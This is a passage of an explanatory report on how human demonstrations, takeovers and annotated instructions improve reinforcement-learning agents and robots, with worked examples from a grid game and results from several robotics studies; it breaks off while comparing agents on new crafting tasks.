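# Using Human Demonstrations, Annotations and Commands in Reinforcement Learning to Improve Explainability and Performance

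## Background: reinforcement learning, human input and the claim about explainability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Supervised learning, by contrast, uses examples labelled with the right answer, which a reinforcement learning agent does not have. Combined with deep neural networks, reinforcement learning has produced programs that beat professional players at hard games. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives AlphaZero, which plays board games, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, as examples.

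Training an agent by reinforcement learning still takes a great many attempts, and people still struggle to tell why the trained network acted as it did. People can shorten the training by demonstrating the task, labelling recordings, writing rules or giving the agent commands while it acts. Some researchers think this help also makes the agent easier to understand, because the agent then works partly with human instructions and concepts.

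### States, actions and rewards

In a simple example, an agent on a small grid must fetch a key, unlock a door and craft an item at a workbench behind the door. The *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The agent has six *actions*: a move in each of four directions, "use" (which picks up the key or unlocks the door) and "craft". After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical *reward*, which here is 1 for crafting the item and 0 for everything else. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt.

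The agent's goal is to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, an item crafted on the twentieth action from now gives a return of 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. If the agent crafts it on the thirtieth instead, the return drops to about 0.23.

The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Suppose the agent stands next to the key, twelve actions from the finished item. If it plays perfectly afterwards, picking up the key has a value of 0.95¹¹, about 0.57. Stepping away and coming back wastes two actions, so stepping away has a value of about 0.51. An agent with correct action values for every state needs nothing else to choose its actions, since it can take the one with the highest value.

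It has to learn those values, though, and this is where a rarely given reward hurts. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, a standard algorithm:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions available there. If all the estimates start at zero, steps that earn no reward leave them at zero, so the agent learns nothing until it first happens to craft the item. With α = 0.1, that first success raises the value of the final action to 0.1. The second success raises the value of the action before it to 0.0095, and each further success extends the learning one more step back along the path.

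A *sparse reward* is one that comes only rarely, for example only when the whole task is finished. The agent on the grid might wait a long time for its first one. If the shortest solution takes twenty actions and an untrained agent picks each from six at random, the chance of hitting that exact sequence is one in 6²⁰, or about one in 3.7 quadrillion. The true odds of success are much better because solutions with detours also count, but they worsen with each additional subtask that must be done in the right order. Practical algorithms pass reward back to earlier actions faster than this basic version does. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network directly, without a table of values, to make actions with high returns more probable. In their simplest form, they also learn nothing before the first reward, because each adjustment is proportional to the return, and the return of every failed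 attempt is zero.

One remedy is to change the reward. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe *reward shaping*, in which a teacher adds rewards for favourable states, such as 0.1 for holding the key, and penalties for bad ones. This is already a form of human input. However, Retzlaff and colleagues warn that an overly specific reward can keep an agent from discovering action sequences that its designers did not think of.

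Even if training succeeds, the agent's choices can be hard to explain. In a grid this small, someone could print the whole table of action values and read it, but a network replaces the table with a large number of weights. According to Qing and colleagues, nobody can follow each parameter and then scale that understanding up to the entire network. The network outputs only six numbers. From scores of 0.57 for "use" and 0.51 for "left", an observer can tell which action the agent will take, but not why it prefers that action. If the agent walks away from the key, it may have a fault, or it may be avoiding a hazard that the observer has missed. Qing and colleagues give the everyday example of a navigation system that loses a driver's trust by choosing an odd route to avoid a traffic jam without giving a reason.

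### What people can supply

Researchers sort human input in several ways. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into reward, action and demonstration. The thesis *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) lists demonstrations, interventions and evaluations. Retzlaff and colleagues add advice on single actions, preferences between two behaviours, and sub-goals. These groupings are useful to people who design training algorithms, but what matters more for explainability is what people can still read in the agent or its records after the input has been used.

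| Form of input | What the person supplies | When the person must be present | Readable trace it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A trajectory of the person doing the task (another expert, such as a program, can also supply one) | Before training, as a rule | Little by itself: examples of what to do, without reasons. Key states in the expert's runs can serve as sub-goals |
| Annotated trajectory | A trajectory with added information, such as the instruction followed at each step | Before training, to write the labels | A sentence or skill code that the policy produces on the way to an action |
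| Marked features or rules | The parts of the input that matter (for instance, where the person looked), or if–then rules | Before training, as a rule | A map of important regions, or rules with a learned weight on each |
| Command | An instruction about what to do next | While the agent acts | The command, and a record of whether the agent carried it out |
| Takeover | The person's own actions after seizing control | Throughout the supervised runs, watching | A log of the moments when the person stepped in, without the reason |
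| Good/bad feedback | A verdict such as +1 or −1 on what the agent has just done | During training, watching the agent or recordings of it | A learned model of what the person approves of, often a network that needs explaining in its turn |

The third column largely reflects how much of a person's time and attention each kind of input takes. A person can record demonstrations in an afternoon, but someone who might have to take over must stay alert for hours, even if nothing goes wrong. During development, researchers often avoid this by replacing the person with a program, called a *synthetic oracle*. Retzlaff and colleagues think such programs can be useful for checking a model before deployment. They also point out that real interventions are not always correct or helpful, and that people may need training and a good interface before their input improves the agent.

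The most promising entries in the last column are those where part of the policy is readable. For example, the agent on the grid might first produce the phrase "fetch the key" and then choose a move based on that phrase and the state. The phrase is a *readable intermediate step*, a part of the policy that people can read and through which information passes to the action. A log of takeovers is also readable, but it is outside the policy and records only where a person disagreed with it.

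### What counts as explainable

Broadly, an agent's *explainability* is how far people can understand and predict what it does and why. The first of two routes to it is to make the policy readable by design. For the grid, a short list of rules would do: without the key, go to the key; with the key and a closed door, go to the door; otherwise, go to the workbench and craft. Decision trees, short programs and equations are also readable by design. Hierarchical policies, in which a high-level part picks a subtask and a low-level part carries it out, are too if people can understand the subtasks.

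The other route leaves the policy opaque and adds an explanation afterwards, called a *post hoc* explanation. The common example is a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choice. Researchers can find these parts by disturbing one region after another and watching how the policy's output changes. On the grid, a map might highlight the key, but it would not show what the agent is going to do about the key.

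Some methods are hard to classify. VIPER, an algorithm from 2018, trains an ordinary neural network and then a decision tree that imitates it. Qing and colleagues classify the tree as a self-explaining policy, while Saulières classifies it as a surrogate model, meaning a readable model that approximates an opaque one. The distinction matters in practice because the tree is the agent's actual policy only if it runs the agent. If the network still does, the tree explains the policy only as accurately as it imitates the network.

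The balance between the approaches seems to have moved. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods imitated and simplified a complex model and that few researchers designed a simple one from the start. Under the heading of interpretable policies, Saulières now counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate. (Eight of the 54 are hierarchical methods whose inventors were after better performance and did not have explanation in mind, and the two surveys did not count over the same range of methods, so the shift is suggestive at most.)

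Retzlaff and colleagues note that authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently and sometimes interchangeably. They draw on a distinction from *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024), in which interpretability means that a model is passively open to understanding and explainability means actively generating an explanation. Saulières knowingly uses one word for both. Qing and colleagues report that the field has no standard definition, and they quote two from earlier work that differ. One is the degree to which a person can understand the agent's decision, and the other is the degree to which a person can consistently predict the result. Someone who has watched the agent on the grid a hundred times may predict what it does perfectly without understanding why.

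Researchers have also not settled on how to measure explainability. Qing and colleagues collect six criteria. Three depend on people's responses or judgement: whether users predict the agent's actions correctly (often called *simulatability*), whether they have confidence in the explanation, and whether the explanation reads convincingly in a worked example. The other three need no users: the agent's return, the robustness of the explanation under small disturbances, and its *fidelity*, meaning how accurately it describes what determines the action. Return is a slightly odd criterion, because a high return does not make an agent's behaviour easier to understand. It is included to check that making the agent more readable has not reduced its performance.

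Qing and colleagues tabulate which of these criteria each of 21 studies of self-explaining agents used. All 21 report return and offer a description of the policy as evidence that it is readable, but only one tested whether users could predict anything. Qing and colleagues call description an informal criterion because it yields no precise numbers.

### The claim that human knowledge improves both

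Researchers in this field have commonly assumed that models that are easier to understand perform worse. Puiutta and Veith describe a "performance-transparency trade-off", in which the best-performing models are the least transparent. Qing and colleagues think the trade-off is looser than that, since decision trees and linear models have done well on some tasks. They say that only a few papers have built human knowledge into explainable reinforcement learning, but that the results "strongly indicate" that doing so is "an effective approach for achieving both high explainability and performance". Their survey first appeared in 2022, and the quoted sentence is in the introduction of a revised version with a 2023 imprint.

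Qing and colleagues cite two studies to support the claim about explainability. LISA, by Garg and colleagues, learns a set of skill codes from trajectories annotated with language instructions. In MCC, by Gao and colleagues, people and agents exchange commands in a multiplayer battle game. Qing and colleagues later describe similar work, including policies built from human-written rules with trainable weights, agents that learn from records of where people looked, and a method that breaks a task into parts by asking people yes-or-no questions about it. There they also claim that human knowledge improves safety.

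Human input could improve both performance and explainability, but through different parts of the data. Suppose people record a few successful runs of a grid game and label the stretches "fetch the key", "open the door" and "craft". The recordings contain the reward that random play almost never reaches, and the labels give the policy something readable to output before it chooses an action. Recordings without labels might speed up training but leave the network as opaque as before. Even with labels, the policy might output the right one while its actions depend on something else.

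Explainability can also help people give better input. Qing and colleagues remark that it is hard to put human knowledge into an opaque agent. Retzlaff and colleagues base much of their argument on this connection. They hold that reinforcement learning always has people in the loop, even when the finished agent works alone, because somebody chose the states, the actions and the reward. They divide the work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and want explanations in all four. During learning, the explanation shows the teacher the current policy and how the last piece of guidance changed it, so that the teacher can give better guidance next time. On this view, explainability is partly a means to better performance. However, citing Glanois and colleagues, they note that explanations are unreliable during learning while the network is still poorly trained, because it has no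 coherent behaviour to explain.

Qing and colleagues also describe obstacles to using human input. Annotating large amounts of data by hand takes a long time; they cite LISA for this, one of the two studies they rely on for the benefits. Expert trajectories are hard to collect for dangerous tasks. The available data may therefore be scarce and vary in quality, with some of it showing people doing the task badly. An agent that learns from such data can end up with a poor policy and poor explanations of it. To address this, they suggest methods that require little input, such as asking people which of two behaviours they prefer.

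Saulières surveys the wider field, covering more than 250 papers selected up to 2024. He sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and how they explain it, and finds no unified way to compare methods. Of the 238 papers squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 compare the explainability of their method with that of another, and the same number include a user study.

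## Training on demonstrations and human takeovers

A demonstration contains a complete path to the reward, which random play on the grid almost never finds. The simplest way to use it is to ignore the reward and copy the person. Policies trained this way often do most of a task well but fail in situations that nobody demonstrated. Researchers therefore combine demonstrations with reward, or have a person watch the agent and take control when it goes wrong. Both methods have worked well, particularly on robots, but an observer still has little idea why the agent acts as it does.

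### Copying the demonstrator

*Behaviour cloning* turns demonstrations into a supervised learning problem. Each recorded state is an input, and the person's action in that state is the right answer. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the recorded actions more probable, by minimising

L(θ) = −E[log π(a | s)]

The average is over all pairs of state s and action a in the demonstrations. If the person chose "use" next to the key and the network gives that action a probability of 0.1, the pair contributes 2.30 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8, it contributes 0.22. For a robot arm, whose actions are continuous movements, a common version minimises the squared distance between the network's movement and the person's. Cloning doesn't need a reward or any trial and error.

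The weakness of cloning is that the network learns only about states in the recordings. Suppose a cloned policy on the grid makes a wrong move once in a hundred steps, and each wrong move puts it on a square that no demonstrator visited. With no example to follow, its next action is little better than a guess and may take it further away. If it never finds its way back, it spends an average of 2.0 steps of a 20-step task off the demonstrated path. In a 40-step task it spends 7.2, nearly four times as many, although the task is only twice as long. Researchers call this the compounding of errors. A policy that could always step straight back would spend only 0.2 and 0.4 steps off the path. Real tasks can be much longer. The robot assembly tasks in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) run to between 1,500 and 6,000 control steps.

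More demonstrations help only if they cover the states the policy reaches. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot on human demonstrations of flipping an object in a pan, using behavior cloning. The robot succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. A cloned policy also has no way to improve on the people it copies, so it reproduces their hesitations along with their skill.

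### Combining demonstrations with reward

Training with reward encourages the agent to depart from the demonstrations where they are poor. Several methods combine reward with demonstrations, and they differ mainly in how closely the policy must match the demonstrations and for how long.

The oldest method is to pre-train the agent by minimising a cloning loss, then fine-tune the resulting weights by reinforcement learning to maximise return. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a top human player. Its developers trained a network to predict 30 million expert moves, then improved it by policy gradients in games against itself. This method needs no new algorithm, and the pre-trained agent is competent enough to earn rewards as soon as fine-tuning begins. But the fine-tuning objective does not include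 the demonstrations, so a few bad updates can erase what the agent learned from them.

Pre-training is also harder for agents that choose actions by their estimated values. Demonstrations show what happens after the expert's action and almost never what happens after the other five actions. Hester and colleagues point out that the network's values for those untried actions are arbitrary. The Q-learning update takes the maximum over the next actions, so it picks the highest of these arbitrary values and spreads it to the network's other estimates.

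Their method, DQfD, deals with this by adding a *margin loss* on every demonstrated state:

J = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a, aₑ)] − Q(s, aₑ)

Here aₑ is the expert's action, and the margin m is zero for that action and positive for all others. The loss vanishes only when the expert's action beats every alternative by at least the margin. Take the agent next to the key, with a value of 0.57 for "use" and 0.51 for stepping away, and set the margin to 0.1. Stepping away then counts as 0.61, and the loss is 0.04, so training pushes the two values further apart. (In this case it pushes too far, since 0.57 and 0.51 were the correct values. The margin makes the agent imitate, and it can distort the estimates in the process.)

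DQfD combines the margin loss with two Q-learning losses and a penalty on large weights. One Q-learning loss covers a single step and the other covers ten. The ten-step loss carries the reward at the end of a demonstration back to its earlier states more quickly. The agent first trains on the demonstrations alone. Then it begins to play and stores its own experience in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past steps that it repeatedly samples to learn from. When the buffer is full, new experience overwrites the agent's older experience, but the demonstrations stay permanently, and a bonus makes the agent sample them more often. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, so it doesn't train the agent to imitate its own actions.

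Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. Over the first million steps, it scored higher in 41 of them than the same kind of agent trained without demonstrations, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat pure imitation on 39 games. On only 14 did it also beat the best demonstration it had received, but these games show that demonstrations can help an agent early without limiting its later performance to theirs. In each state, the original loss corrects only the action that most violates the margin, which is slow when there are many actions. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that corrects every action within the margin, and reports that this version did considerably better in block-building tasks with sparse rewards.

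A later algorithm, RLPD, drops the imitation loss. It keeps human data and the agent's own experience in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each. Otherwise it learns in the standard way. A *critic* network learns action values from both halves, and the policy shifts towards the actions the critic rates highly. If there are 25 demonstrations and the agent has made 1,000 attempts of similar length, each demonstration step appears in training forty times as often as each step from an attempt. The agent therefore keeps training on routes that reach the reward, but its loss does not penalise it for leaving them to take a better one. However, if the critic's values are wrong, there is also no imitation loss to keep the policy close to the demonstrations.

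The tightest hold comes from a penalty for straying from a reference policy π₀, which can be one cloned from people. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, set out the general form. The agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − β E[KL(π ‖ π₀)]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two policies' action probabilities are. The best policy under this objective is

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / β)

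The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the reference policy's average in state s. Suppose people turn left at a junction 90% of the time and right 10%, although turning right is worth 0.2 more. The agent turns right 12% of the time with β at 1, 45% with β at 0.1, and 86% with β at 0.05. If people never took an action, its probability is zero under π₀ and stays zero for the agent, however good the action is.

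The piKL work on Diplomacy uses a penalty of this kind, with a reference policy learned from records of human games. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, so a player depends on others reading a move as friendly or hostile. An agent trained only against itself can settle on conventions that people do not share, which is a good reason to keep it close to human play. Jacob and colleagues, who introduced piKL in 2022, found that it predicted human moves about as accurately as plain imitation did while playing much better. This is unusual evidence that performance can improve without making the agent less predictable, although they measured only how closely its moves match people's and did not test whether a person watching it could say what it would do next.

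### Taking control where the learner goes wrong

All of these methods start from recordings of people doing the task well, so they have few examples of recovering from mistakes. The DAgger algorithm, from 2011, collects the missing examples. It runs the cloned policy, records what the expert would have done in the states the policy reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. After a few rounds, the policy on the grid has examples for the squares beside the path as well as on it. Its errors then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

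Asking people for the right action afterwards is awkward with a robot arm, since few can look at a picture and name the correct velocity for each joint. In a variant of DAgger called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes control when it does badly. Each takeover is a short demonstration that begins in a state where the policy had failed. Training is still imitation, though. Hester and colleagues note that the original DAgger needs an expert available throughout and cannot learn to do better than that expert.

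Luo and colleagues kept the takeovers and replaced the imitation with reinforcement learning. Their system, HIL-SERL, uses RLPD and works as follows:

1. An operator moves the robot by remote control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on them provides the reward: 1 when the task looks complete, 0 otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into the demonstration buffer.
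3. The robot starts practising. The operator watches with a hand on a 3D mouse and takes over when the robot is stuck or heading for a state from which it cannot recover. The operator's movement then replaces the policy's.
4. The system stores the operator's actions in both buffers and the policy's own actions only in the practice buffer.
5. A separate process draws half of each batch from each buffer, updates the networks and regularly sends a new policy to the robot.
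6. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves, until it no longer needs help.

Luo and colleagues found that the robot learned faster from brief, specific corrections than from general help. They warn against long takeovers that finish the task, especially early in training. The person's actions earn the reward at the end of such a run, but the critic credits part of it to the robot's mistake that led to the takeover, and so overestimates the value of that mistake.

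They trained single and paired robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory stick, fitting a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys. They compared the results with those of HG-DAgger, which had the same number of attempts and about as many interventions.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success, imitation (%) | Success, HIL-SERL (%) | Seconds per attempt, imitation → HIL-SERL |
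|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stick insertion | 1.5 | 29 | 100 | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| USB plug: grasp and insert | 2.5 | 26 | 100 | 13.4 → 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95 | 100 | 7.2 → 4.2 |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 100 | 20.3 → 8.8 |
| Timing belt | 6 | 2 | 100 | 9.1 → 7.2 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 100 | 3.9 → 3.8 |

The imitation figure for the pan comes from plain behavior cloning, because taking over in mid-flip is impractical. Across all the tasks, the average success rate was 49.7% for imitation and 100% for HIL-SERL, usually over 100 trials per task. The abstract gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt took six hours. An operator had to supervise for most of the training, which takes far more of a person's time than giving the demonstrations.

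Luo and colleagues repeated three of these tasks with less human input. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, it succeeded 48% of the time on the memory stick, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on the pan. Demonstrations were enough for the pan, which takes a quick flick of the wrist, but the other two tasks need constant small adjustments and also required takeovers. They also tried three methods that tie the policy more closely to imitation, again with 200 demonstrations each. All three did fairly well on the pan, with between 72% and 97%, but none got above 18% on the dashboard, where cloning works badly and an agent that has to stay close to the clone does too.

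### Larger models and fleets of robots

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for each task. Most newer work starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. This model is already trained on demonstrations of many tasks, so it rarely needs to learn a new task from scratch.

Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence note that a robot that copies its own past attempts will keep making the same mistakes. In their method, RECAP, a person therefore labels each attempt a success or a failure, and a value network learns from the labels to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP tags an action "Advantage: positive" if it brought success sufficiently closer, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions given their tags, and when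 deployed, it always receives the positive tag. RECAP assumes that people correct the robot well, so it gives human corrections the positive tag whatever the value network predicts.

RECAP taught robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. On varied laundry and espresso, practice on the robot more than doubled throughput (tasks completed per hour) and roughly halved failures, compared with the same model tuned on demonstrations. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry. For the boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with human takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled after the second.

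It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the takeovers, because the box data mixed them with unaided practice. Without any corrections, the robots improved their throughput on T-shirts and shorts by half and, in another test, learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, succeeding 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues do not expect takeovers to fix everything, because seizing control disrupts the task, even experts do it unevenly, and a correction cannot teach the robot to be a little faster throughout. They use corrections to remove large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, and leave the fine details to practice.

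Xu and colleagues, at the same company, worked on those fine details in March 2026. They kept the large model frozen and trained a small network to adjust its movements during the hardest few seconds of a task, such as when a screwdriver meets a screw. A person decided when to switch from the large model to the small network, could take control during the attempt, and judged whether it succeeded. For each task they collected one to ten hours of demonstrations, followed by 15 minutes to five hours of practice. Success at driving the screw rose from 20% to 65%. The large model was already reliable at plugging in a network cable, so training mainly improved speed, and half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than the fastest human demonstration.

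In Xu and colleagues' comparison, HIL-SERL failed to learn the cable task. HIL-SERL chooses one movement at a time, and at 50 movements per second the reward is hundreds of decisions away. Their network chooses ten movements at once, so the reward has to be propagated back through fewer decisions.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. The robots practised eight tasks for four hours, and their pooled experience was used to train one shared policy. Four of the tasks were restocking shelves and refrigerators, and four were longer jobs such as brewing tea and mixing a cocktail. Operators took over when a robot needed help.

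| Training method | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues, stored data only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Wang and colleagues, with practice | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The methods differ most clearly on the long tasks. HG-DAgger scored 1.00 on two of the shelf tasks but only 0.60 on tea, slightly below the 0.64 of the policy trained only on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues suspect that people's corrections vary too much over a long task. Reinforcement learning can credit earlier steps for the final success and so distinguish good corrections from poor ones. The comparison is less certain because Wang and colleagues built the rival versions themselves, and because human raters gave half marks on long tasks for steps done imperfectly or on a second try.

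A September 2026 study makes the HIL-SERL figures look less secure. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), a Tsinghua University group led by a different Luo, ran the published HIL-SERL code on another robot with 20 demonstrations per task. HIL-SERL succeeded 17% of the time at pushing a block into place, 7% or less at unscrewing a cap and fitting a gear, and 0% at inserting a plug and routing cables. HG-DAgger, which HIL-SERL had clearly beaten earlier, did better on every task but did well only on the easier ones, with 87% on the block, 77% on the cap, 38% on the gear and 5% on the last two. The Tsinghua group's own method succeeded 92% to 100% of the time and needed 18 to 63 minutes of practice to reach 90%.

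People testing a rival's system rarely tune it as carefully as its inventors did, and some of the original HIL-SERL tasks took more than an hour to learn. Still, counting Xu and colleagues, two groups could not get HIL-SERL to work on their tasks. Skilled users have achieved perfect scores with its combination of takeovers and reward, but a team that adopts it should expect to spend time adjusting it.

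The Tsinghua method treats a human takeover as evidence against up to ten of the robot's preceding actions and lowers their values. It also uses successful human runs to learn how valuable each state should be, so the critic does not start by underestimating the value of the early steps in a long task. When the group removed both uses of human data, success at routing cables fell from 95% to 47%.

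They also tested how closely the policy should follow people. Their method marks out a region of actions that resemble human ones and lets the policy improve freely inside it. After 70 minutes, it reached 90% success on the cables, against 45% for a version that kept pulling the policy towards a human-derived action inside the region. For Xu and colleagues, removing such a pull hurt the robot's performance more than any other change. The two results can be reconciled, because both methods keep the policy near human behaviour in some way, and the Tsinghua group dropped the pull only once the policy was already close. Their reference policy was also mediocre, with 65% success, and they trained each version only once. The safest reading is that an agent gains from staying near people early on, and that a constant pull towards a weak reference eventually holds it back.

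Other recent work tries to make better use of the operator's time. Serious failures are rare in ordinary practice, so *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately causes them by making objects slip or shift, then collects corrections from those failures. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions a system that estimates its own uncertainty to determine when it needs human help, which could spare an operator from watching constantly. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots start from human demonstrations, then improve a shared policy without further human actions.

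### What the data explain

None of these robot studies was designed to make the policy easier to understand. They report success, speed and how often people intervened, but do not test whether anyone could predict the robot's next move. A cloned policy may well be fairly predictable to someone who knows the job, because it does roughly what that person would do. But this predictability comes from familiarity and does not extend to situations the demonstrations don't cover. The demonstrations also leave out the person's reasons. If a recording shows someone turning left at a junction, the network cannot distinguish avoiding a hazard from taking the usual route.

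Training on reward can also make an agent's behaviour less familiar to people. Before practice, Xu and colleagues' large model approached the network socket as its teachers would, backed off, adjusted and tried again. After practice, the robot pushed the plug straight in and, if it caught, pressed and wiggled it until it went in. This worked better, but nobody had demonstrated the wiggle, so an operator who had seen only the demonstrations would not have expected it. This complicates the claim by Qing and colleagues that human knowledge brings both explainability and performance. The human data made the better performance possible, but the robot improved partly by moving away from what people do. A penalty like piKL's limits how far an agent can depart from human behaviour, but the agent then misses some good actions that people do not take.

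We can still recover some of a task's structure from expert runs. On the grid, successful runs take different paths, but in all of them the agent holds the key and opens the door. Listing these shared states in order gives a rough outline of the task that nobody had to write down. Luss and colleagues similarly group states by how an expert policy moves between them, then pick a few important states from each group. Liu and colleagues also look for sub-goals in expert trajectories. Such an outline helps an observer predict what the agent will do next, but a person still has to work out why each state matters. The outline can also include steps the task doesn't require, such as walking along the top wall if every demonstrator happened to do so.

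A trained critic can point to important moments too. Luo and colleagues, in the HIL-SERL study, looked for *critical states*, where the choice of action matters most. They took the robot's action in each state, added small random changes a hundred times and measured how much the critic's value varied:

Var[Q(s, a + ε)]

Where the variance is low, the robot can be a little imprecise, but where it is high, a small error would make it fail the task. In the memory stick task, the robot's paths narrowed during training into a funnel leading to the slot, and the states inside the funnel had both high values and high variance. With HG-DAgger, the paths stayed more scattered. Mapping the variance shows where precision matters, but the map is only as accurate as the critic, and the Tsinghua results suggest that critics can be badly wrong about the early steps of a long task.

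Plotting the predicted value over one attempt gives a simpler view. In Amin and colleagues' examples, the value drops when the robot makes a mistake and climbs when it makes progress. Wang and colleagues show it rising through a successful tea-making run and staying low after a failed run stops making progress. An operator could use the plot to find when an attempt went wrong. Both groups present only selected examples, so it is unclear how often the drops coincide with real mistakes.

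A cloned policy that has left the demonstrated path often stalls. On the grid, it might step back and forth between two squares because, from each square, the other looks slightly more like a recorded state. The repeated approach and retreat at the network socket is a milder form of this, and suggests that the policy lacks examples of what to do at the moment of contact. The remedy is to record a few corrections at that point.

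The usual measure of takeovers is the share of steps under human control, which should fall towards zero as success without help rises. It did so with HIL-SERL but did not fall steadily with HG-DAgger. In the Tsinghua group's version with the constant pull, people were still controlling 11% of the steps after 70 minutes. If takeovers cluster at one point, such as when the plug touches the socket, the policy is not learning from the corrections there. Its inputs may lack something the operator can see, or the corrections may contradict one another.

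The success rate during training is a poor measure of what the robot can do alone, because it includes attempts that the operator rescued. Luo and colleagues note that HG-DAgger's true success rate was probably below its training curve for this reason. Measuring unaided performance requires tests in which nobody intervenes, as in the Tsinghua group's final tests.

Neither the recordings nor the takeover log includes a description of what the agent is trying to do at a given moment. *Semantics-to-Contact* criticises current robot methods for learning each task as a single process without separating its stages. Amin and colleagues' model produces a phrase such as "pick up the coffee cup" before it moves, but it learned to do so because its training included sub-task descriptions, and it would not have learned the words from the movements alone.

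## Training on trajectories annotated with instructions

An agent trained on recordings with written instructions can learn to produce a readable intermediate step before it acts. Two studies, from 2020 and 2022, tested this in grid games and with a simulated robot arm. Robotics researchers have since applied the idea on a much larger scale, although programs now write most of the text.

### Writing an instruction before each action

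Chen, Gupta and Marino (2020), in *Ask Your Humans*, built a game much like the grid example. It has a five-by-five board on which the agent picks up tools, opens doors, mines materials and crafts items at benches. The agent has eight actions and at most 100 moves, and the objects start in random places. A task's length is the number of items the agent has to mine or craft, which is one for iron ore and five for a diamond pickaxe. People take about 40 moves to make the pickaxe.

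Online workers supplied the annotated trajectories by playing about 5,600 games covering 14 crafts. Each worker saw the goal, the recipes and the board, typed an instruction, and carried it out before typing the next. Every instruction is therefore paired with exactly the moves that fulfil it. Because workers wrote each instruction before moving, it also records what they meant to do.

The agent consists of a *generator* and a policy. The generator takes the board, the inventory and the goal as input and produces an instruction word by word, such as "go to key and press grab". The policy then chooses an action based on the same inputs and h, the generator's internal vector after the last word. The generator produces an instruction at every move, usually the same one as before, so each instruction lasts 4.8 moves on average.

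Training starts with imitation. For each recorded move, the loss adds an error for the worker's words w and an error for the worker's action a:

L = −Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, s) − log π(a | s, h)

Chen and colleagues then trained the agent with PPO, a policy-gradient reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent earned a reward only for finishing the whole craft. They mixed short and long crafts because an agent that practised only three-step crafts never earned a reward to learn from.

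They also froze the generator before this stage, so that reward changed only how the agent acted on its instructions. The game rewards the agent for making a pickaxe, but doesn't measure whether an instruction fits the situation. When they let the reward signal adjust the generator too, the language became distorted. Suppose that, on the grid, writing "fetch the key" in front of the door happened to make the policy slightly better at opening it. Training on reward would then make that sentence more common at doors, and nothing in the objective would keep the instructions close to what a person would write. The agent might play better while its instructions became less meaningful. A penalty for straying from the human-trained generator, like the one piKL applies to moves in Diplomacy, might also prevent this. Freezing is simpler, but reward then can't correct any instructions the generator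 still gets wrong after imitation.

### Results on new crafts

Chen and colleagues compared their agent with seven others. Three learned by imitation alone: one without language, one with generated instructions, and one that picked its instruction from the 500 most common in the data. A fourth learned from reward alone, and a fifth from demonstrations and reward without instructions. The last two had the full training but replaced the instruction generator with a network that either reconstructed the current state or predicted the next one. These two matter because the generator adds a network to the agent, which might help regardless of what it produces.

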